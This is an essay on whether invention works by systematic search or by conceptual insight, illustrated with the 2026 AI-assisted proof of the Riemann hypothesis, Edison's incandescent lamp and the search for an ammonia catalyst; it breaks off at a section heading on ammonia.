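# Whether technological invention proceeds by systematic search or by conceptual insight

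## The difference between searching and having a new idea

Writers have long disagreed about how people invent things. Some describe an inventor who patiently tries the available possibilities one at a time until something works. Others emphasize a new idea, after which testing is comparatively easy. Historians have described the invention of the incandescent lamp both ways, and drug chemists, mathematicians and AI researchers have much the same argument about their own fields.

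*Search* means trying candidates from a set that somebody can list or generate, and testing whether each one succeeds. This set is the *search space*, the candidates an inventor is in a position to try. The *test of success* is the measurement or check the inventor uses to accept or reject a candidate, such as how many hours a lamp filament burns. *Insight* means a new idea that changes the search space, the test or the statement of the problem, and so adds candidates that were not available before. Most inventions involve both, and the proportions matter a good deal for predicting when an invention will arrive, though they hardly matter for many other purposes.

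### Grind, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) relates this distinction to dates in its assessment of several decades of AI forecasts. It uses the term "grind" for applying hard work and resources to a problem, confident that these will be enough. Hard work alone is not enough when a problem requires insight, because the solution depends on unexpected ideas.

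Armstrong and his co-authors argue that people can predict grind quite well. Project managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, at least when they are not directly involved in it. The extreme case is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the power of computer chips, where the efforts of many engineers average out to a fairly regular curve. A single idea involves no such averaging. As their example of insight, they chose the Riemann hypothesis and asked how anyone would predict when it will be solved.

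Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859. Primes thin out along the number line without any obvious pattern, but mathematicians can say how common they should be on average. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that if the hypothesis is true, the primes never stray too far from that average. Formally, the hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, have real part 1/2 and so lie on one line in the complex plane, the "critical line".

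The Riemann Hypothesis was still open in 2014, after 155 years, but has since been proved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He wrote it in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. By then several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, and two more had confirmed that the theorem was the standard one rather than an easier version.

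Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* collects some predictions made before the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that a proof with AI assistance might come in 2050. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem, one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, would be solved by the end of the year. In August, after Claude had helped with a related question, Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week before. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) called the announcement a huge surprise,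 even after watching AI systems solve one famous problem after another that year.

The superforecasters' estimate was not necessarily bad, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But none of these judgements pointed to 2026 as the likely year, so the example has held up fairly well as a case of unpredictability. People tend to take "nobody can predict it" to mean "it is a long way off", but here the unpredictable event came decades earlier than a leading expert had guessed.

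Armstrong and his co-authors caution that their distinction is one of degree. They also caution that a forecast based on grind first needs a good argument that grind is enough, because giving a more precise date does not make the forecast more accurate.

### Problem solving as search through a space

The idea that thinking is a kind of search comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs in the 1950s and set out their theory at length in *Human Problem Solving* (1972). On their account, a person with a problem has a starting state, a set of permitted moves and a way to recognise the goal. The moves generate a space of states, as the rules of chess generate positions, and solving the problem means finding a path through that space to the goal. For any interesting problem the space is far too large to search in full, so people rely on heuristics, rules of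 thumb that pick out the moves worth trying.

Simon used a safe to illustrate how much guidance helps a search. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, which makes 100¹⁰ combinations, and a burglar who tries them blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one, at about fifty attempts each, and open the safe after about five hundred. The number of combinations is the same in both cases, but with the faulty lock the burglar learns something from a partial success.

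The psychologist Bradshaw, in *Invention and Artificial Intelligence*, applies this picture to invention. The space now consists of possible designs, and inventors move through it by rules such as "join", which makes a new tool out of two old ones with related functions. Joining an awl and a scraper gives a pointed knife, and joining a knife with a screwdriver, a corkscrew and a saw gives the Swiss army knife. Without the restriction to related functions, an inventor would have to consider many more combinations, such as a can opener joined to a computer monitor.

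If the search space is known, a laboratory can calculate how long its search will take. Suppose it has a list of 3,000 substances, exactly one of which works, and can test ten a day. It will succeed within 300 days, and the average wait is about 150 days because the good substance is equally likely to be anywhere on the list. If three of the substances worked, the average wait for the first would be about 75 days. A laboratory that kept no records and drew a substance at random each time would wait 300 days on average for the single good one, and would have a 37% chance of still having nothing after 300 days. A manager who knows the size of the list, the number of good candidates on it and the rate of testing can promise a date, and can bring it forward by hiring a second team.

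Usually, though, the laboratory does not know whether its list contains a solution. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the 3,000 substances works and a 20% chance that none does. Each failure then slightly raises the chance that none works. If *p* is the initial chance that the list contains a solution, and *f* is the fraction of the list tried without success, the chance that it contains one falls to *p*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *pf*).

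| Days without success | Share of the list tried | Chance that the list holds a solution | Chance that the next day's tests succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% | 1 in 375 |
| 75 | 25% | 75% | 1 in 300 |
| 150 | 50% | 67% | 1 in 225 |
| 225 | 75% | 50% | 1 in 150 |
| 270 | 90% | 29% | 1 in 105 |
| 300 | 100% | 0% | none |

Confidence falls slowly at first. After five months of nothing but failures, the chance of success is still two in three, and it takes seven and a half months to fall to even odds. The last column is the *hazard rate*, the chance that success comes in the next short interval given that it has not come yet, and it rises throughout the list. On day 270 the laboratory has more reason than ever to run the next day's tests, even though the project as a whole is less likely than ever to succeed. An outsider could not tell a laboratory with a solution somewhere in its last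 300 substances from one with none, because both would have recorded only failures.

### Changing the space

A puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946 shows what it is like to be in the hopeless laboratory. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and the puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the board. Most people start laying dominoes, get stuck, take a few up and try again. They cannot tell from these failures whether they have been unlucky or are attempting the impossible. An intact board can be completely covered in 12,988,816 ways, so it seems reasonable to expect that there are a few ways to cover the damaged one.

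A chessboard with two opposite corners removed cannot be completely covered with dominoes. Every domino covers one black square and one white, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A solver who sees this has stopped searching among arrangements of dominoes, which would only have produced more failures, and started counting colours.

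The philosopher Margaret Boden drew the general distinction in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She calls a structured style of thinking with its own rules, such as tonal music or the chemistry of a given period, a conceptual space. People can explore a space and find things in it that no one had noticed. Much good work in art and science does this. People can also transform the space by dropping or changing one of its rules, and then have ideas that were previously impossible. One of her examples is August Kekulé, who worked out the structure of benzene in the 1860s. Chemists were used to thinking of carbon compounds as open chains of atoms, but Kekulé closed the chain into a ring, a structure no one could have found by listing every open chain.

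Boden's "exploration" is close to search, and her "transformation" is close to insight. She also recognised a third kind of creativity, combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, which is hard to classify as either. It looks like insight to someone who would never have thought of the combination, but like search to someone who imagines trying the combinations in order.

### Whether insight is only a larger search

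Simon did not accept that insight needed a separate explanation. For *In Search of Insight* (1990), he and Craig Kaplan studied people working on the damaged chessboard puzzle. Some subjects got a blank board, and others got one whose squares were labeled "bread" and "butter" in alternation. The labels made the pairing of squares obvious, and the subjects who had them solved the puzzle faster. Kaplan and Simon concluded that the solvers were searching all along. After failing to find an arrangement of dominoes that worked, the solvers began to search for another way to represent the problem, using ordinary heuristics such as attending to whatever stayed the same across their failed attempts. Geraint Wiggins made a similar point in 2006 when he formalized Boden's account, arguing that transforming a conceptual space amounts to exploring a space of conceptual spaces.

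The psychologist Donald Campbell had gone further in 1960, proposing that every real gain in knowledge, including creative thought, comes about by blind variation and selective retention, as in biological evolution. One process produces variations, another selects among them, and the organism keeps those that survive. By "blind" he meant that a thinker going beyond what is known cannot tell in advance which variation will turn out right, not that all variations are equally likely. Much of this trial and error happens in the head, where it takes little effort and leaves no record. On this account, a flash of insight is a success that follows many failures the thinker did not notice.

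Bradshaw's examples count against a simple version of this view. Around 1900 American inventors patented paper clips in various shapes, all nearly flat and looped back on themselves to grip a stack of paper. Bending wire at random would mostly produce tangled three-dimensional forms, so the inventors were choosing their variations with the purpose in mind. Campbell could fairly answer that this knowledge came from earlier trials, but that makes his thesis hard to test, because any sign of foresight then counts as evidence of earlier blind trials.

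Even if Simon and Campbell are right about the psychology, the forecaster's difficulty is almost unchanged. The laboratory with 3,000 substances can promise a date because it can count them. Nobody could have counted the ways of representing the chessboard puzzle before one of them worked, or said what share of them a solver had tried. Nobody can schedule a search through a space that nobody can yet describe, even if a psychologist could describe it afterwards.

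Even modest ignorance about the size of the space can make the expected remaining time grow as the search proceeds. Suppose the laboratory thinks it equally likely that its one good substance lies among 3,000 candidates or among 30,000, and that it tests them in no particular order at ten a day. At the start, its expected wait is about 825 days. After 270 days without success, the probability that the space is the small one has fallen to about 10%, and the expected further wait has risen to about 1,230 days. Each day spent searching a known list brought the end a day nearer, but here the expected wait is longer after nine months of work than it was at the start. This is still a simple case, because the laboratory has only two possibilities to consider, both with a definite size.

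The useful distinction between search and insight depends on who is looking and when. The same step may be an insight for people who cannot yet describe the space of possibilities it lies in, and a search for later people who can describe that space or search it much faster. This is perhaps the best way to understand the remark that the difference is one of degree.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an awkward case. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March 2026 that a solution would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had connected. Alpöge's own description sounds more like a new connection. In the announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he set the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, one of them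 already new, and that Claude then far outpaced him. The argument descends from a method Sergei Stepanov used on an analogous problem about curves over finite fields. The proof therefore drew on an old method, a new idea, a human choice of direction and a great deal of very fast work by a machine, and it is not obvious how to divide the credit among them.

An earlier result on the same subject makes the division look even harder to draw. In August 2026 Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman, again with Claude, raised the proportion of zeta zeros known to lie on the critical line from slightly more than 5/12 to slightly more than 2/3. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) asks whether mathematicians could have reached this result 26 years earlier by combining two existing papers, one by Bombieri and one by Murty and Zaharescu, and gives a new proof of a bound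 of this kind using only those two papers. This suggests that the necessary ideas had been in print for a quarter of a century, but nobody had combined them.

Ye's case doesn't show that a search would have worked, because Ye knew which two papers to combine. A literature of 10,000 relevant papers contains about 50 million pairs. Trying ten pairs a day would take just under 14,000 years, while trying a million a day would take fifty days. (Real attempts to combine two papers are far less uniform, but the orders of magnitude illustrate the point.) Whether search can replace an idea may therefore depend on the speed of the searcher and the effort needed to test each result, both of which change with time. Lean, for example, has made testing a written-out proof quick and very reliable.

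It is not yet clear how much of the full proof consists of new concepts. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000 within five days, and that Alpöge admits the original contained many unnecessary developments. This is roughly what one would expect from a wide search that kept much of what it found along the way. But MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz has since set out the core of the argument in six pages, and an argument that can be shortened that much probably has a central idea. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites the Fields medallist James Maynard as noting that no human yet fully understood the proof. Until someone does, describing it as the result of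 either insight or search is partly a guess.

### Four questions for any invention

The lamp, ammonia synthesis, the aeroplane, the nuclear chain reaction, new medicines, neural networks and the AI systems that now look for proofs all combine search and insight, but in different proportions and orders. Four questions help to identify the proportions and order in each case.

1. **Were the space and the test known beforehand?** Some inventors start with a list of candidates and a measurement that settles each one within hours. Others have a clear test and no idea what to put through it, or plenty of candidates and no test that says why they fail.
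2. **How many candidates did people try, and what guided the choice?** A count of trials means little without the second half of the question, as the burglar with the clicking dials shows.
3. **Which idea changed the space, and could more search have replaced it?** The answer has to go by what people had at the time: their instruments, their money and the speed at which they could test.
4. **What could a well-informed contemporary have forecast?** This means someone who knew the field and did not know the outcome. Actual forecasts from the period are the best evidence, where they exist, because hindsight makes almost any idea look as if it had been next on the list.

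## The incandescent lamp: testing filaments for a design already reasoned out

Thomas Edison and his staff tested a great many materials for the electric lamp between 1878 and 1880 at Menlo Park, his laboratory in New Jersey. They had worked out beforehand what electrical properties the filament, the part that glows, had to have, and much of the testing makes little sense without those requirements. The lamp is still the usual example of invention by search, and in the popular story Edison tried thousands of substances until one glowed without burning out.

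The notebooks from Edison's laboratory survive, so historians can compare the story with what happened there day to day. Friedel (1986) used them to reconstruct the invention in *Edison's Electric Light*, and the Thomas A. Edison Papers, an editorial project at Rutgers University, has published many of the pages.

### Why the earlier lamps failed

Electric arc lamps already lit streets and lighthouses in 1878. In these lamps, a current flows continuously across a gap between two pieces of carbon. One arc gave about 4,000 candlepower, while a household gas jet gave only ten or twenty. Engineers called the problem of making small electric lights "subdividing the light".

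The alternative was incandescence, heating a thin conductor with a current until it glows. Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light* describes several decades of failed attempts with platinum and carbon. Platinum does not burn, but it has to come close to its melting point before it gives a useful light, so a little too much current destroys it. Carbon can stand far more heat, but it burns in whatever air is left in the bulb. Edison tried strips of carbonised paper in 1877 and got about eight minutes of light from one. Thomas A. Edison Papers' *The Platinum-Filament Lamp* explains that the hand pump in his laboratory left too much air behind.

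### The cost of copper

In September 1878 Edison visited the Connecticut workshop of William Wallace, who was building arc lights, and a week later the New York Sun published Edison's plan to replace gaslight in lower Manhattan. He meant to copy the gas companies closely. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Conceiving the System* lists central generators, underground mains, meters, and lamps in converted gas fixtures. Gas customers could turn off one jet without affecting the others, so Edison's lamps had to work independently too. This ruled out a series circuit, a single loop in which one broken lamp puts out all the rest. He needed a parallel circuit, in which each lamp has its own path between two shared mains.

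Lamps wired in parallel need a lot of copper if their resistance is low. A lamp's power is the square of its current times its resistance, so a 100-watt lamp with a resistance of 1 ohm draws 10 amperes at 10 volts, while a 100-watt lamp of 100 ohms draws 1 ampere at 100 volts. The heat lost in the wire leading to the lamp is also proportional to the square of the current. If the wire has a resistance of 0.1 ohm, it wastes 10 watts with the 1-ohm lamp and 0.1 watt with the 100-ohm lamp. Alternatively, the company can accept a 10-watt loss with the 100-ohm lamp and buy a hundredth of the copper.

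On a shared network the problem grows with the number of customers. Suppose *N* lamps, each of resistance *R*, are connected in parallel at the far end of mains of resistance *r*. The power lost in the mains, as a share of the power the lamps use, is then *Nr*/*R*. With 100 lamps and mains of 0.01 ohm, the mains would lose as much power as the lamps used if each lamp were 1 ohm, but only 1% as much if each were 100 ohms. Apart from raising *R*, the company can cut this loss only by reducing *r*, which means thicker copper. George Barker, the physicist who had taken Edison to see Wallace, later estimated that an area needing $100,000 of copper with Edison's lamps would have needed about $200 million of copper with an earlier inventor's.

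It is not clear exactly when Edison understood all this. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, he had decided by November 1877 that high-resistance lamps suited parallel circuits best, and his laboratory certainly understood the saving by November 1878, when his chief assistant, Charles Batchelor, criticised a rival design for needing enormous conductors. Invention & Technology puts the discovery around the end of 1878. On either date, Edison knew the requirement many months before there was a lamp that met it. The physics was decades old, and St George Lane-Fox filed a provisional specification for a high-resistance lamp in England in October 1878.

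The requirement for high resistance narrowed the search considerably. At a given temperature, the power a filament gives off depends on its surface area, so a lamp of a chosen brightness needs a roughly fixed surface area. Halving the filament's thickness and doubling its length keeps the surface area the same but raises the resistance eightfold. The filament therefore had to be as long and thin as possible without breaking, and made of a fairly poor conductor. Resistance also had an upper limit, because higher resistance requires higher voltage, and Edison settled on 110 volts partly because shocks became more dangerous above that. In practice he was looking for about 100 ohms.

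### A year with platinum

Edison also started with a second idea, which turned out to be poor. He thought of a lamp as something like a telegraph instrument, and tried to keep the platinum wire from melting with a regulator, a switch that cut off the current whenever the wire got too hot. His telegraph work had made him very good at designing such switches, and he and his staff built dozens of them that autumn. The lamps flickered, melted or gave too little light.

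In January 1879 Edison stopped to find out why the platinum was melting at lower temperatures than it should. His experiments suggested that air entered the pores of the hot metal and weakened it, so he put the wire in a vacuum. This required better pumps, so the staff read through the scientific journals, hired a glassblower, and combined two existing designs of mercury pump, one that worked quickly and one that removed more of the air. With a good vacuum, the lamps no longer needed a regulator.

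The platinum filaments still had too little resistance, so the staff had to wind long, very thin wires into spirals, which kept breaking. Platinum was also expensive. Edison wrote to mining districts and American diplomats in search of new deposits, and had four of his men extracting platinum from the waste of gold mines. As late as 8 October 1879, his assistant Francis Upton wrote in a *Technical Note* on insulated platinum spirals that "all the known oxides are to be tried". The search was very systematic, but it hardly mattered two weeks later.

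### Thread, cardboard and bamboo

The solution was carbon, which Edison had already rejected. It had failed in 1877 because the vacuum pump was inadequate, but the pump was now much better because Edison had spent most of a year improving it for his work on platinum. This differs from the simple model of search, in which a laboratory rules out each failed material permanently.

The laboratory was making lampblack, a fine soot, for its telephone transmitters. According to the first newspaper account, quoted in the Thomas A. Edison Papers, Edison was absent-mindedly rolling some between his fingers when he noticed that it formed a thread, and he thought of coiling it like platinum wire. Batchelor tried for two weeks to make the spirals but failed. Early on 22 October he tried a straight piece of carbonised cotton thread instead. Its resistance started at 113 ohms, and it gave about half a candle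 of light. After 13½ hours the staff turned it up to at least 30 candles, and an hour later the bulb overheated and cracked.

According to legend, a lamp burned for forty hours, but Invention & Technology reports that the laboratory's records contain no evidence of it. Upton's *Technical Note* of the same day calculated that an inch of thread could provide 100 ohms. He described another thread lamp that ran steadily for two or three hours before its resistance concentrated in one spot. Edison seems to have seen these results as promising but not as a finished product. His patent application of 4 November still described a spiral, according to Constituting America's *November 4, 1879*, and he treated the thread lamp as the start of a new line of experiments.

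The work began to look like the popular story only at this point. On 27 October Batchelor listed twenty materials he had carbonised, including woods, papers, cork, coconut hair and fishing line. By 16 November the best was a horseshoe of ordinary cardboard, and Edison used cardboard filaments in the lamps he showed to the public on New Year's Eve.

Cardboard was good enough for a demonstration but not for a product that had to burn for hundreds of hours. Under the microscope Edison saw that its fibres were thrown together at random, dense in some places and sparse in others, and he concluded that he wanted a plant with long, parallel fibres. A chemist, Otto Moses, surveyed the scientific literature on carbon, and the experiments soon concentrated on grasses and canes. In July 1880 Flammer's *Notebook Entry* recorded eight lamps with filaments of bamboo, rye straw, palmetto, paper and bast,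 the inner bark of certain trees. The two bamboo filaments both came from the top of a fan. An assistant later remembered Edison noticing the fan beside his microscope, though the notebook's editors say it is uncertain why he tried bamboo. The Thomas A. Edison Papers report that he had chosen bamboo for the commercial lamp by early December.

The worldwide hunt mostly came after the laboratory had found bamboo promising. William Moore, an agent, left for China and Japan in the summer of 1880 and found the Japanese variety that Edison used for years. Later expeditions went to Brazil, Cuba, Florida, the upper Amazon, India and Burma. James Ricalton, a school principal, spent exactly a year going round the world and came back with bamboo that tested much better than the kind in use. By then Edison had developed an artificial filament, and Ricalton believed that nobody ever put his find to practical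 use. The hunts cost about $100,000, and those after Moore's seem to have changed very little.

### What Swan had and what he lacked

Joseph Swan, a chemist in Newcastle, had chosen carbon long before. He made a lamp with carbonised paper around 1860, gave up because he could not get a good enough vacuum, and returned to the problem in the late 1870s with better pumps. *All About Inventions and Discoveries*, an old British popular history, describes how he exhibited his lamp on a battery of 50 cells and later lit the rooms of the Newcastle Literary and Philosophical Society. The Society's lighting is usually dated to October 1880, a year after Edison's thread lamp, so the book is too generous in claiming that Britain had adopted incandescent lighting before Edison succeeded even in the laboratory.

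At the beginning of 1879, Swan was ahead of Edison in one respect: he was working on carbon in a good vacuum while Edison was struggling with platinum. But Swan's lamp had low resistance because its carbon was a short rod that conducted well. Such a lamp works well a few feet from its battery, where the copper costs almost nothing, so his demonstrations gave him no reason to reject the design. He moved to thin filaments of treated thread in 1880, and in 1883 the two men merged their British businesses.

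### The space and the test

In 1878 the list of plausible materials was short and known to everyone in the field. Edison changed the test. Earlier inventors had mostly tested lamps for brightness and life, but he also considered their resistance and what a district full of them would cost to run. In a *Letter* home of 16 November 1879, Upton was already estimating that the lamps could compete with gas at 50 cents a thousand cubic feet. The staff could measure resistance in minutes, and by the summer of 1880 a life test generally took only about twenty-four hours. A staff member named Howell, quoted in Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Notebook Entry* for that August, recalled bets on which lamp would fail next.

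### How many candidates they tried

The popular counts vary a lot, and the best known have little to do with the lamp. Smithsonian Magazine's *7 Epic Fails Brought to You By the Genius Mind* repeats Edison's supposed remark about finding 10,000 ways that will not work. The nearest sourced version is "several thousand things that won't work", which the quotation collection WIST (2004) traces to a 1910 biography. In that account, Edison's associate Walter Mallory recalls him saying it about a storage battery.

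The figure of 6,000 plants does concern the lamp. It comes from the same biography, published thirty years after the event, and covers the later years of the search for a fibre as well. Today in Science History repeats the figure but says the chosen fibre came from South America, when it came from Japan.

Numbers recorded at the time are smaller. Batchelor listed twenty materials in October 1879, and the lamps in Flammer's list of July 1880 are numbered 1253 to 1260. If the numbering started at one and had no gaps, the laboratory had made about 1,260 lamps in that series. Many of them repeated a material, and the eight on Flammer's list used only five. "Thousands of failures" could therefore be a count of lamps over several years, but it is probably far too high as a count of the different substances Edison had tried when he chose bamboo.

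### Whether more searching could have replaced the idea

Invention & Technology describes two traditional pictures of Edison, as a tireless experimenter who searches through natural materials and as a research manager who starts from a vision of a complete lighting system. It finds neither quite right, and the events support parts of both.

The argument for putting the system first is that a search with the wrong test would have found the wrong lamp. Researchers who wanted only a bright, durable filament would have had good reason to prefer a thick carbon rod, which is easier to make and less likely to break. They could have tested 10,000 materials by that standard and ended up with a lamp nobody could afford to connect. American Heritage's *1879* calls the switch from platinum to carbon the key decision, but Swan had made the same choice nineteen years earlier without producing a lamp that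 could replace gas.

However, knowing that he needed high resistance did not lead Edison to carbon. He knew it for most of the year he spent on platinum, and Lane-Fox, who had the same requirement on paper, did not beat him to a commercial lamp. Edison got there first at least partly because he had money, a skilled staff and the best pumps, and could drop one approach and have a new lamp burning two weeks later. In an 1890 interview, abstracted in Review of Reviews' *The Genius of This Electric Age. Mr. Edison and His Ideas*, he described his method as working at a theory "till it is proved to be incorrect". This is a kind of search through theories as well as materials. Fast exploration determined who succeeded and when, but on balance the system idea seems harder to replace because it defined success.

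### What a contemporary could have forecast

In September 1878, after a few days' work on regulators, Edison publicly announced that he would have the problems under control within weeks. Klein, writing for the History channel, says he promised a bulb within months. Investors took him seriously enough that gas shares fell steeply.

| What happened | Date | Time after the promise |
|---|---|---|
| First promising carbon-thread lamp | 22 October 1879 | 13 months |
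| Public demonstration at Menlo Park | 31 December 1879 | 15 months |
| Bamboo chosen for the commercial lamp | Early December 1880 | about 27 months |
| Regular lamp production | March or April 1881 | about 30 months |
| Pearl Street station opens in Manhattan | 4 September 1882 | 4 years |

The sceptics did worse. In about February 1879 William Preece, one of the most eminent electricians in England, told a London audience that subdividing the light was an "absolute ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp. By then, eight months before the thread lamp, one expert had said the problem was nearly solved and another had said it was insoluble. Edison was wrong about the date because he thought he only had to find the right regulator, and no regulator would have given him a good lamp. Armstrong and his co-authors warn against this mistake of forecasting from effort without first checking that effort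 is enough.

Forecasting became easier after October 1879, though less so than one might expect. Upton was delighted on 2 November, complained a week later that the light was "a continued trouble", and was delighted again on the 16th. By then the staff had a filament of about the right resistance, a cheap supply of alternatives and a test that took a day, so a careful observer could reasonably have expected a commercial lamp within a year or two. They still took another thirteen months to settle on bamboo.

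## Ammonia synthesis: a known reaction and a search for its catalyst

The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and most of the world's nitrogen fertiliser comes from it. Chemists had known the reaction for about a century before they could use it, because they lacked a good catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. The German chemical company BASF found one by testing many materials. This is about as close to pure search as a major invention gets, though the searchers also needed some ideas about where to look.

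### A forecast about wheat

The British chemist William Crookes, in his *Address of the President before the British Association* (1898), warned that the world was running out of wheat. He calculated that if every wheat-growing country planted all the land it could spare, harvests would keep up with the number of bread-eaters only until 1931. After that, farmers would need more wheat from each acre, and so more nitrogen. Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat can use nitrogen only when it is "fixed", or combined with other elements, as in ammonia or nitrates. The main source was sodium nitrate from the Chilean desert. Crookes thought farmers would need an extra 12 million tons a year, and that at this rate the deposits would last about four years.

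Crookes proposed a method in the speech, though people often remember it as a statement of need. An electric arc can make the nitrogen in air burn, and he estimated that power from Niagara Falls could produce nitrate this way for £5 a ton, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate. He did not consider combining nitrogen with hydrogen.

Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort*, notes that some contemporaries thought Crookes exaggerated, and that estimates of the Chilean reserves ran from two decades to more than a century. But Crookes's method did work. Kristian Birkeland and Samuel Eyde developed an arc furnace in Norway in 1903, and their factory was in full commercial production by October 1907. The furnace used so much electricity that it made sense only near cheap hydroelectric power.

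### Heat, pressure and speed

One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen form two molecules of ammonia, and the reaction gives off heat. The reaction also runs in reverse, and ammonia breaks up into the two gases. Given enough time, the two directions balance and the share of ammonia stops changing. This balance, called equilibrium, limits how much ammonia a single pass of gas can yield.

Because forming ammonia releases heat, a higher temperature shifts the balance back towards the separate gases. Higher pressure favours ammonia, because four molecules turn into two and take up less room. Haber (1920), in *The Synthesis of Ammonia from Its Elements*, gave the equilibrium figures, rounded here, for a mixture of three parts hydrogen to one part nitrogen:

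| Temperature | Ammonia at 1 atmosphere | At 100 atmospheres | At 200 atmospheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 °C | 15% | 81% | 86% |
| 500 °C | 0.13% | 10% | 18% |
| 1,000 °C | 0.004% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Nitrogen barely reacts at 200 °C, despite the high yield shown in the table, because the two atoms in its molecule are so tightly bonded. Enough heat to make it react also eliminates most of the yield. A catalyst speeds up the forward and reverse reactions equally, so it cannot change the yields in the table, but it can make the reaction fast enough at a temperature where the yield is still acceptable.

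### Failed attempts and a dispute over the figures

In March 1900 the physical chemist Wilhelm Ostwald told BASF that he had made ammonia by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over hot iron. BASF asked Carl Bosch, a recent hire, to repeat the experiment, and Bosch found that the ammonia came from nitrogen already in the iron. Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, considers Ostwald's methods correct in principle, since he used a catalyst, removed the ammonia and recirculated the remaining gas. Iron, like Edison's carbon, was a good candidate that failed its first trial for reasons largely unrelated to its merits. Henry Le Chatelier tried high pressure in France in 1901, but Wikipedia's *History of the Haber process* reports that an explosion killed one of his assistants.

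Fritz Haber, a physical chemist in Karlsruhe, took up the problem in 1903 after a proposal from an Austrian chemical firm. Two years later he and Gabriel van Oordt reported that at 1,023 °C the gases contained 0.012% ammonia at equilibrium. Haber did not think such a low yield could be the basis of an industry.

Haber's figure was also wrong. Chemists could already calculate how an equilibrium changes with temperature, but only after measuring the reaction itself to find an unknown constant in their equation. In 1906 Walther Nernst published a theorem that let him calculate the constant from the heat capacities of the pure substances. His result for ammonia was well below Haber's. At a meeting in Hamburg in 1907 he called Haber's numbers very inaccurate and proposed measuring again under pressure, which would yield more ammonia to detect.

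The correct figure is roughly a third of the one Haber had published, so better theory at first made the process look even less promising. But the quarrel led Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol to work at high pressure, which Haber had avoided because of the technical difficulties. It also gave BASF measurements and a theory that agreed, which the company could trust when estimating yields at 200 atmospheres.

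### Haber's apparatus

On 2 July 1909 Haber and Le Rossignol demonstrated a laboratory machine that made ammonia continuously. A pump drove the compressed gases over a hot catalyst, a cooler liquefied the ammonia, and the unreacted gas returned to the catalyst. The process could therefore work despite a low yield per pass, and the important measure became how much ammonia a given volume of catalyst could make in an hour. Ekstrand (1920), in the *Award ceremony speech* for Haber's Nobel Prize, put this at about 250 grams per litre of catalyst space with iron, and considerably more with uranium or osmium.

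Haber's best catalyst was osmium, a rare metal that manufacturers had been using for lamp filaments. In his American patent, reproduced by Today in Science History, he claimed 8% ammonia at 175 atmospheres and about 550 °C, roughly three-quarters of the equilibrium yield. Bosch (1932), in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, put the world's supply of osmium at a few kilograms, and Johnson puts it at several dozen. BASF bought it up, but either amount was too small to support a large industry. Uranium was easier to get, but traces of oxygen or water ruined it.

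### Mittasch's search

BASF gave the search for a cheaper catalyst to Alwin Mittasch, a former student of Ostwald's. The company redesigned Haber's laboratory reactor to run for long periods, and according to Bosch it kept 24 of the new reactors running day and night for years. Johnson reports that the laboratory used up to 20 at a time and tested 50 to 100 materials a week. With all 20 in use, each reactor would have tested two and a half to five samples a week. The tests were slow because they had to show that a catalyst would last as well as work.

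Earlier work guided Mittasch's choice of samples. BASF had spent years trying to fix nitrogen through other compounds, and its chemists knew that small additions could greatly help a catalyst or poison it. In the usual account, the breakthrough came in November 1909, when an assistant tried a piece of magnetite, an iron ore, from Gällivare in northern Sweden. It worked far better than pure iron. Other magnetite samples did not, which suggested that something in the Swedish ore was helping, so the chemists began adding likely impurities to pure iron, singly and together.

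BASF applied for a patent on mixed catalysts on 9 January 1910. The company settled on porous iron with small amounts of alumina (aluminium oxide) and an alkali. Haber had insisted on pure materials. He wrote to the company's board that iron, after hundreds of trials in pure form, "finally worked in an impure state" (Johnson's translation).

### A tube that hydrogen could not burst

Meanwhile, Bosch was trying to build a reactor larger than a laboratory model. His first two steel tubes, with walls about 30 mm thick, burst after 80 hours. Bosch, who had trained in metallurgy, examined the steel under a microscope and saw that hydrogen had entered the hot metal and removed its carbon, leaving it brittle and cracked.

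Bosch's staff tested all the metals that seemed suitable for protecting the steel. Hydrogen either destroyed them or passed straight through. Bosch then realized that the wall had to withstand the pressure and keep the gas in, but that one piece of metal did not have to do both. He put a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong steel jacket and drilled small holes through the jacket. Hydrogen still seeped through the lining and made it brittle, but it escaped through the holes before it could build up pressure and attack the jacket. The first reactor of this kind dates from March 1911.

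### The space and the test

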